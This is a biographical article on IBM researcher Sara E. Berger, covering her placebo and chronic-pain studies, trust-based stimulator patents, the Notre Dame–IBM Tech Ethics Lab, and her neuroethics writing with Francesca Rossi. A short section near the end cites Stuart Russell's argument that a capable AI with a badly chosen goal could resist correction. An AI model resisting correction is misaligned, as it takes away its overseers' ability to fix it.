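# Sara E. Berger: from pain neuroscience to responsible technology at IBM

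## Berger's training, career and present posts

Sara E. Berger is a neuroscientist and senior research scientist at IBM Research. She wrote her doctorate on chronic pain, spent her first years at IBM trying to measure pain with sensors and machine learning, and now studies the ethical and social effects of new technology. She is also IBM's director of the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, an IBM-funded research programme at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Some of her writing is about neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or change signals from the nervous system. This work belongs to neuroethics, the study of the ethical questions that neuroscience and neurotechnology raise.

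### From Macalester College to IBM

Berger earned a degree in neuroscience from Macalester College in Minnesota in 2010, with a minor in women's, gender and sexuality studies, and a doctorate in neuroscience from Northwestern University in 2016. Both dates come from Wiegand's profile *Driving the Future of Ethical Technology*, which Macalester published in July 2022. Berger's dissertation was on chronic pain and the placebo response, which is an improvement in symptoms after taking a treatment with no active ingredient.

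She then joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State, probably no later than 2018. Wiegand reports that by July 2022 Berger had finished four years of client-facing work with a medical device company. The patients in that project had spinal cord stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to the spinal cord to dull pain. Berger's team collected data from wearable and environmental sensors and used machine learning to combine it with the patients' own reports. Wiegand doesn't name the company, but it was probably Boston Scientific, which makes such implants. Patent Leaderboard's *Sara E. Berger* (2025), an index of US patents, credits Boston Scientific with four of the twelve patents on which Berger is an inventor.

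Berger was a Research Staff Member in May 2021, according to the notes for a podcast interview, Metacast's *#200 The Story of IBM Research with Neuroscientist Sara Berger* (2021). That year, MIT Technology Review named her one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 for her work on pain. Her biography for the magazine's Innovators Under 35 festival, MIT Technology Review's *Sara Berger*, begins with pain measurement and adds that she had recently taken up neuroethics and was helping to build tools that make researchers think about the risks of their own projects.

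By June 2022 Berger was affiliated with the Responsible and Inclusive Technologies team (R&I), an IBM Research group that studies the social effects of the company's technology. Stacy Hobson, a cognitive scientist, had lobbied for such a group after IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and she launched it in 2021. In 2023 Berger was one of 15 scientists and engineers in Yorktown Heights, Rio de Janeiro and Zurich who reported to Hobson, according to IBM Research's *IBM's Stacy Hobson wants to build tech that works for everyone*.

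### Why she turned to ethics

Berger traces the change to her time at Northwestern, when private companies began approaching her research group with ideas for using its findings. The group had used brain imaging to identify biomarkers, measurable signs in the body, that could predict who would develop chronic pain after an injury and who would respond to a placebo. Wiegand reports that Berger feared her research could do harm in the wrong hands and began to think hard about the ethics of her field.

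Wiegand does not name the companies or the uses they had in mind. The worry is presumably that a scan that predicts chronic pain could help insurers avoid covering patients, as well as help doctors treat them early.

Although the interest of businesses had alarmed her, Berger came to think that business might be better placed than academia to put values-driven research into practice. Wiegand does not explain how Berger's alarm led to this conclusion. Perhaps she reasoned that a company decides what to build and on what terms to sell it, while a university laboratory has little say over who uses its published findings. If so, the place to stop misuse is inside the company, but Berger's explanation does not settle whether a researcher employed there can stop it.

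She also gave this explanation in retrospect, to her old college six years after her doctorate, and the writer paraphrased it. It is better evidence of how she explains the move than of why she made it.

By then she was concerned about the harm that well-meaning teams can do, as well as about misuse. In the same profile she points to health apps whose designers assume that everyone has an internet connection, and to clinical trials that miss people without transport, childcare or paid time off. "Good intentions mean nothing", she told Wiegand, unless they lead to real benefits for people. She had just begun a theoretical project on how companies and laboratories develop technology, and aimed to design a model of responsible research that affected communities would help to shape.

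### Present posts

In August 2026 IBM Research's *People* page gave Berger's title as "IBM Director of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab; Sr. Research Scientist". "IBM" distinguishes her from the lab's other director, Megan McDermott, who holds the post for Notre Dame. The two sign the lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) as co-directors. In September 2025 the IBM page called Berger "Director", without "IBM". The staff list on the lab's own *People* page gives both women the title of director, with their institutions beside it.

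McDermott, who trained in anthropology and came from Notre Dame's institute for global development, leads the lab's planning and operations and coordinates its faculty, doctoral students and outside partners. Walton writes in *Megan McDermott joins ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab as new Notre Dame director* that Berger "spearheads IBM's side".

The date Berger took over is not public, but it fell between April 2024 and January 2025. When the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab (2024) announced its grants in April 2024, its director was Nuno Moniz of Notre Dame and its associate director was Heather Domin of IBM. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024 CFP Projects* (2025), the programme for a forum on 22 and 23 January 2025, lists Berger as "IBM Lab Director". The title of IBM's representative changed from associate director to director over the same period.

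Berger has also had a role in IBM's internal review of AI projects. A speaker biography for an April 2025 conference session, part of the International Neuroethics Society's *Neuroethics 2025* (2025), describes her as a "focal point" for the IBM AI Ethics Board, a role distinct from board membership. IBM (2024) explains that focal points are the first people colleagues in a business unit consult about an ethical concern. They assess individual uses of AI, try to reduce the risks, and refer cases that need further review to the board. The questions include what data went into a system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later turn it to a harmful purpose. IBM has since renamed the board the Responsible Technology Board.

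In a notice for a seminar on 22 April 2026, Penn State (2026) called Berger a manager as well as a senior research scientist. IBM's own short listing from that August leaves out "manager", though she most likely does supervise staff.

### How the Tech Ethics Lab works

In 2020, IBM committed $20 million over ten years to the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, according to the lab's *About Us* page. A six-member steering committee governs the lab, with three members from each institution, including a co-chair. IBM's members are a company controller, the chief operating officer of IBM Research, and Betsy Greytok, a lawyer who, according to IBM, also co-chairs the Responsible Technology Board. Notre Dame's are the philosopher Meghan Sullivan and two senior administrators.

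The lab's best-known activity is its call for proposals, an open competition for research grants. It announced the winners of the first in January 2022, in the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announces funding for proposals*, and its later announcements, forum programme and annual report supply the rest of these figures:

| Awards | Theme | Proposals | Projects funded | Money |
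|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Six themes, among them scale, prediction and persuasion | More than 100 | More than two dozen | Over $500,000 |
| 2023 | Auditing AI | Not given | 19 | Over $930,000 |
| 2024 | The ethics of large-scale models | Not given | 17 | $942,117 |
| 2025 | Collaboration between people and AI | 99 | 6 | $345,000 |
| 2026 | Dignity and agency of workers as AI agents spread | 10 | 5 | Up to $20,000 each, then up to $100,000 each for teams that win a second phase |

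"Large-scale models" in the 2024 call means AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, that learn from vast amounts of data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The 17 winning teams came from about a dozen countries. One team, at a university in Colombia, worked on a system for searching the records of that country's truth commission. Another, in Munich, used theatre to communicate research on AI ethics.

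In 2025 the lab cut the number of grants but hardly changed their average size, which was about $55,000 in 2024 and $57,500 in 2025. The lab described this as a change of strategy, away from the open call and towards other kinds of collaboration. One was a 2024 investment of almost $300,000 in eleven projects that paired 10 Notre Dame faculty members with 15 IBM researchers. Another was the 2025 appointment of three Notre Dame professors as "program chairs", each with $100,000 a year for a renewable three-year term (Walton, 2025, *Meng Jiang, Paul Scherz, and Tim Weninger named ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab*). Together, the three chairs cost nearly as much each year as the entire 2025 call.

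### A company that pays for ethics research

A sponsor can shape research by deciding which questions to fund, even if it censors nothing, so it matters who picks the projects. Little public information exists about this. According to the forum programme, a "selection committee" made the choice in 2025, but its members are not named.

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024-2025 Call for Proposals* gives the fullest statement of the rules. Anyone affiliated with IBM was ineligible, and Notre Dame staff could join a team but not lead one. Winners kept ownership of their results and had to release them under open licences. The judges were to weigh novelty, engagement with ethical issues, strength of method, quality of writing and use of resources, none of which refers to IBM's interests. These rules offer real protection, especially the open licences, which make it hard for a sponsor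 to suppress a result. But no rule in the packet keeps IBM staff off the selection committee.

The rules also applied to that one call, and the lab has since moved much of its spending elsewhere. Notre Dame investigators lead or co-lead three of the five projects that won money in 2026. The eleven paired projects include IBM researchers by design, and Berger is one of those researchers. She and Luis Felipe Rosado Murillo, an anthropologist at Notre Dame, used fieldwork and benchmark tests to study how human assumptions shape the way people evaluate language models. The lab launched the paired projects in 2024, possibly before she became a director. A published selection procedure would clear up the overlap between her roles, but the annual report contains none for these projects.

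One of the lab's paired projects built a tool for measuring the business value of spending on AI ethics, a topic that suits IBM, which sells AI governance software. *Raise the Bar 2025*, the directors' analysis of the lab's October 2025 conference at IBM's Manhattan offices, makes a similar case (Berger and McDermott, 2025). It cites an IBM study in which companies that invest more in AI ethics had up to 30% higher operating profits than competitors. The study is the sponsor's own research and shows a correlation, and profitable companies may simply have more to spend on ethics.

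Some of the 2026 grants, however, fund research on topics that are uncomfortable for IBM, which sells both consulting and AI software. Paul Leonardi of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is studying firms that get workers to encode their expertise into AI products, which may then redefine the workers' jobs. Aruna Ranganathan of Berkeley is studying how AI tools intensify work when people take them up voluntarily. A lab-funded audit of one of IBM's own products would be a harder test, but no project in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 rounds has that as its declared subject.

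### Collaborators

Berger's co-authors have changed with her work. At Northwestern she worked in the neuroscientist A. Vania Apkarian's pain laboratory. Her partners in the IBM pain projects included James Kozloski, Anup Kalia and Jeffrey Rogers, who share two patents with her on adjusting pain-relieving stimulation according to measurements of trust. The US patent office granted these in June 2024 and June 2025, well after she had turned to ethics, but patents often take years to issue, so the dates are little guide to what she was working on by then. A side project on language produced a 2024 paper on how people align their speech with a conversational partner's, which *Rachel Ostrand CV* lists as joint work by Ostrand and Berger.

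Since moving to responsible technology, Berger has worked mainly with colleagues on the R&I team, including Hobson, Vagner Figueredo de Santana and Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval. At the Tech Ethics Lab, she has worked mainly with McDermott and Murillo.

Berger's best-known co-author is Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics and the other co-chair of its Responsible Technology Board. They have written two articles together, and neuroethicists tend to cite Berger for their work on neurotechnology. Berger has also written more than one paper with de Santana and Becerra Sandoval, so Rossi is not clearly her most frequent collaborator on the published record.

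## Research on chronic pain and the placebo response

In her doctoral research, Berger studied whether it is possible to predict which patients with chronic back pain will improve on an inert pill. Her dissertation, *Predictive Mechanisms of Placebo Analgesia in Chronic Back Pain Patients* (2016), reports three studies from one clinical trial at Northwestern. One tested brain scans and personality questionnaires as predictors, and another tested the way patients talked. The third compared the pain that patients rated each day with the pain they later remembered. Most remembered it as worse than they had rated it, and the size of the exaggeration depended on their strongest pain and their most recent mood. Trial patients who are asked at a clinic visit to sum up their pain over the past week will therefore give skewed answers.

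Berger ran the trial with Etienne Vachon-Presseau, a colleague in Apkarian's laboratory. Vachon-Presseau, Berger and colleagues published the brain and personality results in Nature Communications as *Brain and psychological determinants of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients* (2018). In pain trials the placebo response is often as large as the effect of the drug, so a drug that works can look useless. If researchers could predict the response, they could balance their trial groups, and doctors might use it as a treatment.

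### The placebo trial

The team recruited 129 people with chronic low back pain and analysed 63 of them. Of these, 43 took placebo pills and 20 got no treatment. Five more took real medicine, a painkiller and a stomach protector, so that staff could truthfully tell everyone on pills that they might be getting a drug. The team left these five out of the analysis.

Each patient made six visits over about eight weeks. At the first, patients filled in questionnaires, agreed to stop their usual pain medication and began rating their pain from 0 to 10 twice a day on a phone app. After two weeks of baseline ratings, they had a brain scan and started the pills. They took the pills for two weeks, stopped for a week, took them for two more weeks and stopped again. They had four scans in all, one before and one after each course of pills. The untreated patients followed the same schedule without pills.

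The researchers tested each patient separately to decide who had responded. They shuffled the patient's baseline and treatment pain ratings 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled ratings showed a drop as large as the real one. A patient counted as a responder if this happened less than 5% of the time in either course of treatment. This method allows for pain that swings widely from day to day, and it classifies a small but steady improvement as a response.

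By this test, 24 of the 43 patients on placebo responded (56%), compared with 4 of the 20 untreated patients (20%). The untreated group matters because chronic pain rises and falls by itself, and people tend to join a trial when their pain is bad. If a fifth of the placebo group would have improved anyway, that is about 9 of the 43 patients, so the pill accounts for roughly 15 of the 24 responses. Without an untreated group, all 24 would have been attributed to the pill.

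The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but its size is uncertain. With only 20 untreated patients, the true rate of improvement without pills could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. At the top of that range, the pill would account for only about 5 of the 24 responders. The untreated patients also knew they were getting no pills, which may have affected their ratings.

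The pills affected only how strong the pain felt. On a questionnaire about the pain's sensory and emotional qualities, patients in every group improved about equally.

### What set the responders apart

Responders' brains differed from those of non-responders before they took the first pill. In responders, the combined volume of three structures involved in emotion, memory and reward (the amygdala, hippocampus and nucleus accumbens) was greater on the right side of the brain than on the left. Non-responders had thicker cortex in part of the right frontal lobe.

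The scans also measured connectivity, or how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together. In responders, part of the prefrontal cortex had a stronger link to a motor region and weaker links to the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem area that helps to dampen pain. The difference in the brainstem link had faded by the fourth visit. The other differences lasted through all the scans, so they may be fairly stable, at least over two months.

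Among the personality measures, emotional awareness and openness to experience were associated with greater relief. A third trait, the tendency not to distract oneself from discomfort, was also associated with relief, but the paper's plot caption links it to less relief and its discussion section links it to more.

The researchers asked about positive and negative expectations before each course of pills, and responders and non-responders gave similar answers. This is surprising, since many studies have described expectation as a main cause of the placebo response. But a modest effect could easily go undetected in a trial of 43 patients, and people may not be able to report what they expect from a pill.

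The team then tested whether the measures could identify responders among patients the model had not seen. They trained a model on 42 of the 43 placebo patients, had it classify the one left out, and repeated this for each patient. Using 38 questionnaire scores, the model classified 31 patients (72%) correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 85%. Labeling every patient a responder would have been correct for 24 (56%), so the result is weak, though encouraging for a first attempt.

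Brain scans alone classified patients no better than chance, and adding them to the questionnaires lowered the accuracy to 65%. The scans were more useful for predicting how much relief a patient would get. Connectivity and questionnaires together explained 36% of the variation in relief, but the connectivity model failed when the team applied it to scans from later visits. The dissertation had credited a combination of scans and personality traits with telling responders from non-responders, but in the published test the questionnaires were enough without the scans.

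No single questionnaire score distinguished the two groups after the researchers corrected for testing so many. A model could still reach 72% by combining weak signals, but with 38 signals from 43 people, it could also pick up chance patterns in the sample. The trial also could not show whether the same people respond twice, because pain relief from the first course continued into the weeks without pills and affected the baseline for the second.

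### From scans to speech

Questionnaires cost much less than brain scans, and conversation costs even less. The researchers had interviewed patients about their pain and their lives at the last visit, and Berger looked for signs of the placebo response in the transcripts. She used latent semantic analysis, which represents words as points in a mathematical space and places words close together if they appear in similar contexts in a large body of text. Researchers can then measure how close an interview is to a concept such as fear, even if the patient never uses the word.

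In *Quantitative language features identify placebo responders in chronic back pain*, Berger, Branco and colleagues (2021) analyzed the language of interviews with 62 patients, 42 of whom had taken the placebo. Their model identified responders with 79% accuracy from more than 300 language features. Three features explained 46% of the variation in relief: how close the patients' language came to "identity" and to "stigma", and how many words they used about achievement.

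These interviews took place after the treatment. A patient whose back has hurt less for weeks may well talk differently about life, so the model may be detecting relief that has already happened. The researchers argued against this, saying that the language features did not reflect general effects of treatment and correlated with personality traits measured at the start. Interviewing patients before treatment addresses the problem better, and the group did that in a second trial with new patients and staff.

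Nunes, Furrer and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Prediction and Understanding of Placebo Responses in Chronic Back Pain*, reanalyzed the interviews from both trials with newer language models. Berger is the third of nine authors and is listed under the R&I team, so she has continued to do pain research since moving to ethics. The older method gave each word one fixed meaning. The new one used Longformer, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account, which helps when patients describe pain in metaphors. The researchers first trained it further on 1,893 posts from a Reddit forum about back pain.

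On the first trial's interviews, the model reached 74% accuracy with patients it had not been trained on, slightly below the older method's 79%. The second trial was harder because its interviews lasted about three minutes instead of 27 and covered only four of the original 16 topics. The full model's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers had planned for this and retrained the model on the four shared topics alone, which raised its accuracy to 70%.

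The 70% accuracy is uncertain because the second trial had only 20 placebo patients, 8 of whom responded. The model classified 14 of the 20 correctly, and labeling everyone a non-responder would have been correct for 12. The result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Longformer is small and old by 2026 standards, and a current model might find more in the same transcripts, but it would still have to learn from the same patients.

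Nunes and colleagues also examined which ideas the model linked to each group. It linked "hope" and "sharing" to responders, along with sentences of resignation such as "I just live with it". It linked "anxiety", "avoidance" and talk of seeking medical information to non-responders. The researchers treat these links as hypotheses, and they do not claim that a person who responds once will do so again. One could speculate that people who have stopped searching for a cure are more open to what a pill seems to do.

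### Measuring pain at IBM

Berger came to IBM through this research. Guillermo Cecchi, an IBM scientist who works on language and mental states, sat on her thesis committee and co-wrote the trial and language papers. At IBM she worked with him and others on the larger problem of measuring chronic pain, which doctors still do mostly by asking patients to rate it with a number.

IBM's partner in that work was Boston Scientific. According to a patent that lists Berger as an inventor, the invention came from a joint research agreement between the two companies. In Boston Scientific's *Pain patient states* (2023), the company's vice president of research and development says the collaboration began six years earlier. The data came from NAVITAS and ENVISION, two multi-clinic studies of people eligible for spinal cord stimulation.

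Patients in the studies answered daily questionnaires and wore smartwatches, and their doctors added reports. Axios' *Scientists are working with AI to measure chronic pain* (2021) also lists sleep data, heart rate and voice recordings. Researchers then used machine learning to search the combined data for patterns that accompanied changes in pain. Jeffrey Rogers, who managed digital health research at IBM, told Axios the aim was to predict a patient's pain early enough for doctors to intervene.

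The main product was a set of five "Pain Patient States". According to Boston Scientific, every patient moves between them, and each state sums up mood, alertness, sleep, medication, mobility and pain intensity. A doctor could watch for a patient moving into a worse state instead of comparing scores from one visit to the next. The company also hopes to build a closed-loop system that uses the states to recommend treatment adjustments.

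The project's scientific papers came later, and Berger did not co-write all of them. She is first author of Berger, Agurto and colleagues' *The Impact of COVID-19 on Chronic Pain*, which groups stimulation patients by many measures at once to study how they coped when the pandemic cut them off from care and company. She is not an author of Reinen, Agurto and colleagues' *Defining and validating a multidimensional digital metric of health states* (2025), which is evidently the formal scientific account of the states. IBM researchers also continued the work on speech, and in *Exploring chronic pain experiences* they describe applying a large language model and acoustic analysis to thousands of written and spoken responses from a long-running stimulation study.

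MIT Technology Review named Berger one of its Innovators Under 35 for this line of research. Her biography for the magazine says the research aims to measure pain better, help patients and physicians communicate, and perhaps personalise treatment. Better communication would be useful even if nobody ever finds an objective measure of pain.

### The trust patents

All twelve of Berger's patents concern what the inventors call "trust dynamics". The four that belong to Boston Scientific cover pain stimulators. The earliest of these, *Adjustment of Analgesic Stimulation Parameters Based on Trust Dynamic Measurements* (Kozloski, Kalia and colleagues, 2022), describes a system that estimates how much a patient trusts someone and changes the implant's settings accordingly.

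The system measures a patient's trust by tracking promises made to them. Suppose a clinic, or a chatbot acting for it, tells a patient that a nurse will call on Tuesday. Software analyzes their written or spoken conversations to determine whether the nurse called and how the patient reacted. It then predicts how inclined the patient is to trust the other party and produces a trust score, which it can also use to estimate the patient's "pain susceptibility." The drawings show sensor readings and brain-imaging data as further inputs.

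The system then alters the electrical pulses that the implant sends to the spinal cord. It can change their strength, frequency, duration, type or pattern, and in one version larger changes in trust lead to larger adjustments. Afterwards it measures trust again and repeats the process.

Kozloski and colleagues cite two studies by members of Apkarian's laboratory on predicting placebo responses from brain scans. Presumably they reasoned that pain relief depends partly on a patient's confidence in the treatment, so a device that tracks this confidence could compensate for its loss. But distrust can be justified, and adjusting the current does nothing for a patient whose clinic repeatedly breaks its promises. The system would also have to monitor private conversations between patients and the people who treat them.

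The patent does not show that anyone built the device, but the inventors saw wide uses for the idea. Patent Leaderboard lists eight more IBM patents by the same four inventors that apply measures of trust to prescriptions, medical procedures, treatment services, drug delivery and participation in clinical trials. Losing a prescription because of a low trust score would be more serious than having a pulse setting changed.

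### The 2022 review

By the time the first stimulator patent appeared, Berger was writing critically about such technologies. In *Assessing Pain Research* (2022), she and Alexis Baria, a colleague on the R&I team, reviewed six ways of studying pain: self-reports, speech, visual art, sensors, brain imaging and machine learning. They described what each method can do, whom it might exclude or harm, and what assumptions about pain it relies on.

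Berger and Baria criticize methods that Berger had used herself. Rating pain every day, as the placebo patients did, can change how the pain develops. Brain-imaging studies exclude people with certain implants or medical histories, and those who can't spare the time or lie still. The two researchers also raise the possibility that popular imaging methods cannot meaningfully describe how the brain works, and that the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere. In the 2018 trial, the scans had added nothing to the questionnaires for identifying responders.

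Berger and Baria view speech more favorably. Researchers have linked pain to loudness, pitch, breathiness and speaking rate, and to word choices such as pronouns and metaphors. People already talk throughout the day, so recording them could spare patients some forms, and it lets them describe pain in their own words. But the way people talk about pain varies with age, gender, culture and native language, so a model that works for one group may fail for another. Speech recognition also makes more mistakes with voices unlike those in its training data. Berger and Baria suggest tuning it to each patient by having them read a short passage aloud.

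They also object to treating fluent speech as the normal way to express pain. Some autistic people communicate pain in ways that standard measures miss, and people with speech impediments may not fit models of typical conversation. Pain can also be too severe for words, and a system that analyses sentences won't detect groans unless it is designed to.

Sensors can collect data without requiring patients to use words. A watch can track heart rate and movement, a pad under the mattress can record sleep, and motion detectors can show whether someone still cooks and leaves the house. Much of the difficulty comes from using sensors at home, where a bed sensor can't easily tell the patient from a partner, a child or a dog. Some devices also work less well on darker skin, and patients may forget that a device is on and share things they never meant to. Many products turn raw signals into scores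 using secret formulas, so researchers can't check the scores.

More fundamentally, Berger and Baria object to the belief that sensor readings are more objective than what patients say. They point out that people choose which sensors to use and how to label the data, and that bodily readings leave out the social side of pain. The criticism applies to Berger's own project. Seven months after the review, Boston Scientific was presenting the five states as a way to "objectively measure chronic pain", although the states were based partly on patients' answers to daily questionnaires.

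Cameras that read pain from faces are the review's clearest case of harm. Clinicians tend to underrate the pain of women and people of colour, so a system trained on clinicians' judgements can learn to underrate it too. Berger and Baria also describe a study with the opposite result, which they call uncommon. A neural network trained on images of knees was 61% better than traditional measures at predicting the pain that patients reported, and it accounted for far more of the racial disparity in pain.

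## Ethics of neurotechnology: the articles with Francesca Rossi

In 2022, Berger began publishing on the ethics of neurotechnology as a whole with Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, has co-chaired IBM's ethics board since 2019. Their first article, *Addressing neuroethics issues in practice*, appeared that year in the neuroscience journal Neuron. Their second, *AI and Neurotechnology*, appeared in 2023 in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists.

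Both articles argue that makers of neurotechnology can borrow methods from AI ethics. That field has dealt with privacy, fairness and accountability for years, and neurotechnology raises many of the same problems. Some problems are larger in neurotechnology, or new, so the borrowed methods will need changes. The Neuron article focuses on how technology companies' lessons from AI could help the whole industry put neuroethical principles into practice faster. The 2023 article compares the two fields issue by issue.

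IBM had addressed the subject before either article. According to Axios' *The tricky ethics of neurotechnologies*, the company's research director, Darío Gil, presented a first set of principles at a symposium with Columbia University in November 2020. The principles committed IBM to mental privacy, autonomy, transparency and an equal chance for people to choose whether to use the technology.

### Devices that read, write or do both

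Berger and Rossi sort devices by what they do with neurodata, which is data that a device collects from any part of the nervous system or infers from its signals. Neurosensing devices, such as the brain scanner in Berger's placebo trial and electrodes that record epileptic activity, read neurodata. Neuromodulating devices write it by changing the nervous system's electrical activity, chemistry or structure. Examples include deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease and the spinal cord stimulators from Berger's early IBM work.

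Bidirectional devices do both. Some need no surgery. A wristband, for example, can pick up nerve signals, infer the movement the wearer intends and give feedback through touch.

*Can AI principles make neurotechnology more ethical?* (2022), ITU News' account of a talk by Berger and Rossi, explains that medical authorities regulate implants heavily, but neurotechnology that doesn't require surgery often escapes that scrutiny. Berger's example was a smart helmet that monitors drivers for fatigue. Its data may be noisy or come from too narrow a group of people. Unless the maker tests it on different head sizes and on people with unusual neurodata, the helmet could wrongly classify an alert driver as tired.

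In 2023, devices could decode imagined handwriting and intended movements, and reconstruct mental images very crudely. IBM's *Promoting the Responsible Advancement of Neurotechnology* (2021) denied that a brain-computer interface could read a person's complete thoughts or work as an accurate lie detector, then or in the near future. Many of the dangers in the 2023 article therefore concern what neurotechnology "may one day" do. That day is getting closer, at least for patients. *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that brain implants were entering clinical practice by September 2026.

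### The eight issues

The 2023 article defines eight core issues in neuroethics:

| Issue | What it means | How neurotechnology compares with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Nobody collects, interprets or disturbs a person's neurodata without consent | Most neural signals are unconscious, so people may not know what they share |
| Agency and autonomy | People can think and act with intention, without coercion or manipulation | A device can alter neural activity directly, perhaps without the person noticing |
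| Identity | A person's sense of self, which biology, culture and experience all shape | Changes to mental processes may change the self |
| Fairness | Just treatment of users and non-users, and fair access to the benefits | Devices may act on traits that people cannot see or control in themselves |
| Accuracy | Measurements, interpretations and stimulation code are correct | It is hard to pinpoint which signals a device collects or changes |
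| Transparency | Makers are open about what a device can do and how they use neurodata | Largely the same problem as in AI |
| Security | Unauthorised people cannot see, change or destroy neurodata | Neurodata can identify a person, and may be harder to anonymise |
| Well-being | Physical and mental health, including effects on communities and nature | Some brain scans leave pollutants in water |

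The article discusses accuracy and security the least, and the reasons in the table are the closest it comes to arguing for either.

Of the eight issues, only transparency falls mostly within what AI ethics already covers. Berger and Rossi also put value alignment there, the effort to make a technology act in line with human values, but it is not one of the eight. They think the other seven issues are, or could become, larger or different in neurotechnology. So AI ethics can provide mostly methods and few finished answers. Even transparency remains unsolved, though AI researchers have tools for it. In the 2022 talk, Rossi called some of the most successful AI techniques "kind of a black box" and said that systems that keep learning make transparency even harder.

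The best reason for treating neurotechnology separately is that a stimulator can change neural activity directly and in real time. Ordinary software affects the nervous system through what people see and hear, usually slowly and indirectly. Direct stimulation raises questions about agency and identity that have seldom come up in AI ethics, although Berger and Rossi note that bioethicists met the identity question earlier, with organ transplants and drugs that enhance abilities. This reason does not apply to a headset that only records neural activity.

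The case for special rules on data from devices that read brain activity depends on consent. A patient can leave a question on a form blank but cannot withhold a signal they are unaware of. Berger and Rossi admit that most behavioural data raises the same problem, since people's clicks also reveal things they never meant to share. They reply that people still presume their own minds are private. That presumption explains why losing this privacy would be a shock, but it is a weaker reason to give neurodata special rules.

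*Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) takes the opposite approach and argues that laws based on use would protect basic researchers without holding back science. On that view, an employer who infers a worker's mood from a headset should face the same rule as one who infers it from typing.

Some scans require contrast agents or tracers, and Berger and Rossi warn that gadolinium, a toxic metal used in MRI, is turning up in rivers and drinking water. They also say, incorrectly, that fluorine-18, a radioactive tracer, does not degrade in the environment. Half of it decays in under two hours, and almost none is left after a day.

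### An implant that predicts a seizure

Berger and Rossi apply the issues to an implant for epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Electrodes record signals from the patient's brain, and an AI system classifies them and predicts whether a seizure or tremor is coming. If so, the implant stimulates the brain to prevent it. Engineers call this a closed loop because the device keeps recording brain signals after each pulse and adjusts the stimulation in response.

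The device acts too quickly for a doctor or the patient to approve each pulse, so much of the ethical work has to happen before and after. Fairness comes up at every stage. The researchers first have to recruit a representative group of patients and let them help set the goals of treatment. Some patients may care less about the number of seizures than about side effects that keep them from working. The engineers and designers should be a diverse group too.

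Next, the team tests the hardware and software on a representative set of patients to make sure the electrodes pick up signals equally well in everyone. If they don't, the AI system learns from poor data for some patients and predicts their seizures less reliably. The team then looks for bias in the algorithm. Once the implant is working, the team checks whether the stimulation helps different groups equally and whether side effects affect some groups more than others. Patients, caretakers and clinicians also give feedback on the device's effects.

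These steps are sensible but hard to carry out. Early trials of brain implants are small, as Berger's placebo trial was, and can miss large differences between groups. None of the steps deals with price, although the article elsewhere lists unaffordable devices as a fairness problem. A company could complete all of them and still sell an implant that works equally well for everyone but that some people cannot afford.

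Other issues appear only at certain points. A change in identity, for example, might show up after long stimulation, and then only in conversation with patients, not in hardware tests. Berger and Rossi therefore want patients involved from the start through participatory design, in which the people a technology affects help shape it.

### What neurotechnology could borrow

Most of the 2023 article's list of reusable work concerns organisation:

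- consulting people from many fields and groups to identify problems
- principles, guidelines and best practices
- technical methods, such as reducing bias in data and federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stays where it was collected
- education and training
- governance frameworks, international standards and laws

With federated learning, hospitals could train a seizure predictor together without pooling their patients' brain recordings. The questions that focal points at IBM ask about AI projects would also apply to an implant with little change.

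Berger and Rossi propose first mapping the ethical issues that neurotechnology shares with AI and those it magnifies, then updating AI ethics frameworks to cover both. They want AI ethics bodies to include neuroscientists and neuroethicists, who rarely serve on them, as well as anthropologists, lawyers and people whom earlier technologies have harmed or left out. They would also use more than 20 sets of guidelines that neuroethicists have already written.

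IBM's 2021 paper, which drew on a joint report with the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is more specific. It recommends that manufacturers provide off switches, in hardware where practical, use encryption, and be especially open about devices that send signals to the brain. It would also bar using inferences from brain-computer interfaces to judge truthfulness in court, choose employees or students, or decide who is eligible for legal benefits. The 2023 article doesn't name any use that a company should refuse to build for.

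### AI control and value alignment

The 2023 article lists "control and value alignment" last among its seven main AI ethics issues. Berger and Rossi wrote that AI was "very far from achieving forms of intelligence close to humans", or even to animals. They attributed the worry about control to the public's unfamiliarity with the technology, and treated it as a concern that would apply if AI reached a higher form of intelligence.

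Berger and Rossi cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but his argument does not depend on what the public knows. A capable machine with a badly chosen goal could have reason to resist correction even if everyone understood how it worked.

Berger and Rossi published that judgement in March 2023. AI has since become far more capable and now outperforms most people at many kinds of mathematics and programming. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The joint statement is therefore a poor guide to what Berger thinks of such systems.

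AI's progress also affects the comparison between AI and neurotechnology, which assumes that AI influences minds only weakly and indirectly. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, compares the potential of systems combining AI and neurotechnology to that of large language models, which it describes as shaping their users' thoughts, emotions and preferences. If that description is right, software alone already raises some of the questions about autonomy that Berger and Rossi associated mainly with implants.

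### Did AI ethics work?

The long list of principles and tools in the 2023 article is evidence of effort, but the article doesn't show that the effort succeeded, because it describes no cases in which AI ethics stopped or changed a harmful product. IBM's retreat from facial recognition would have been an obvious candidate.

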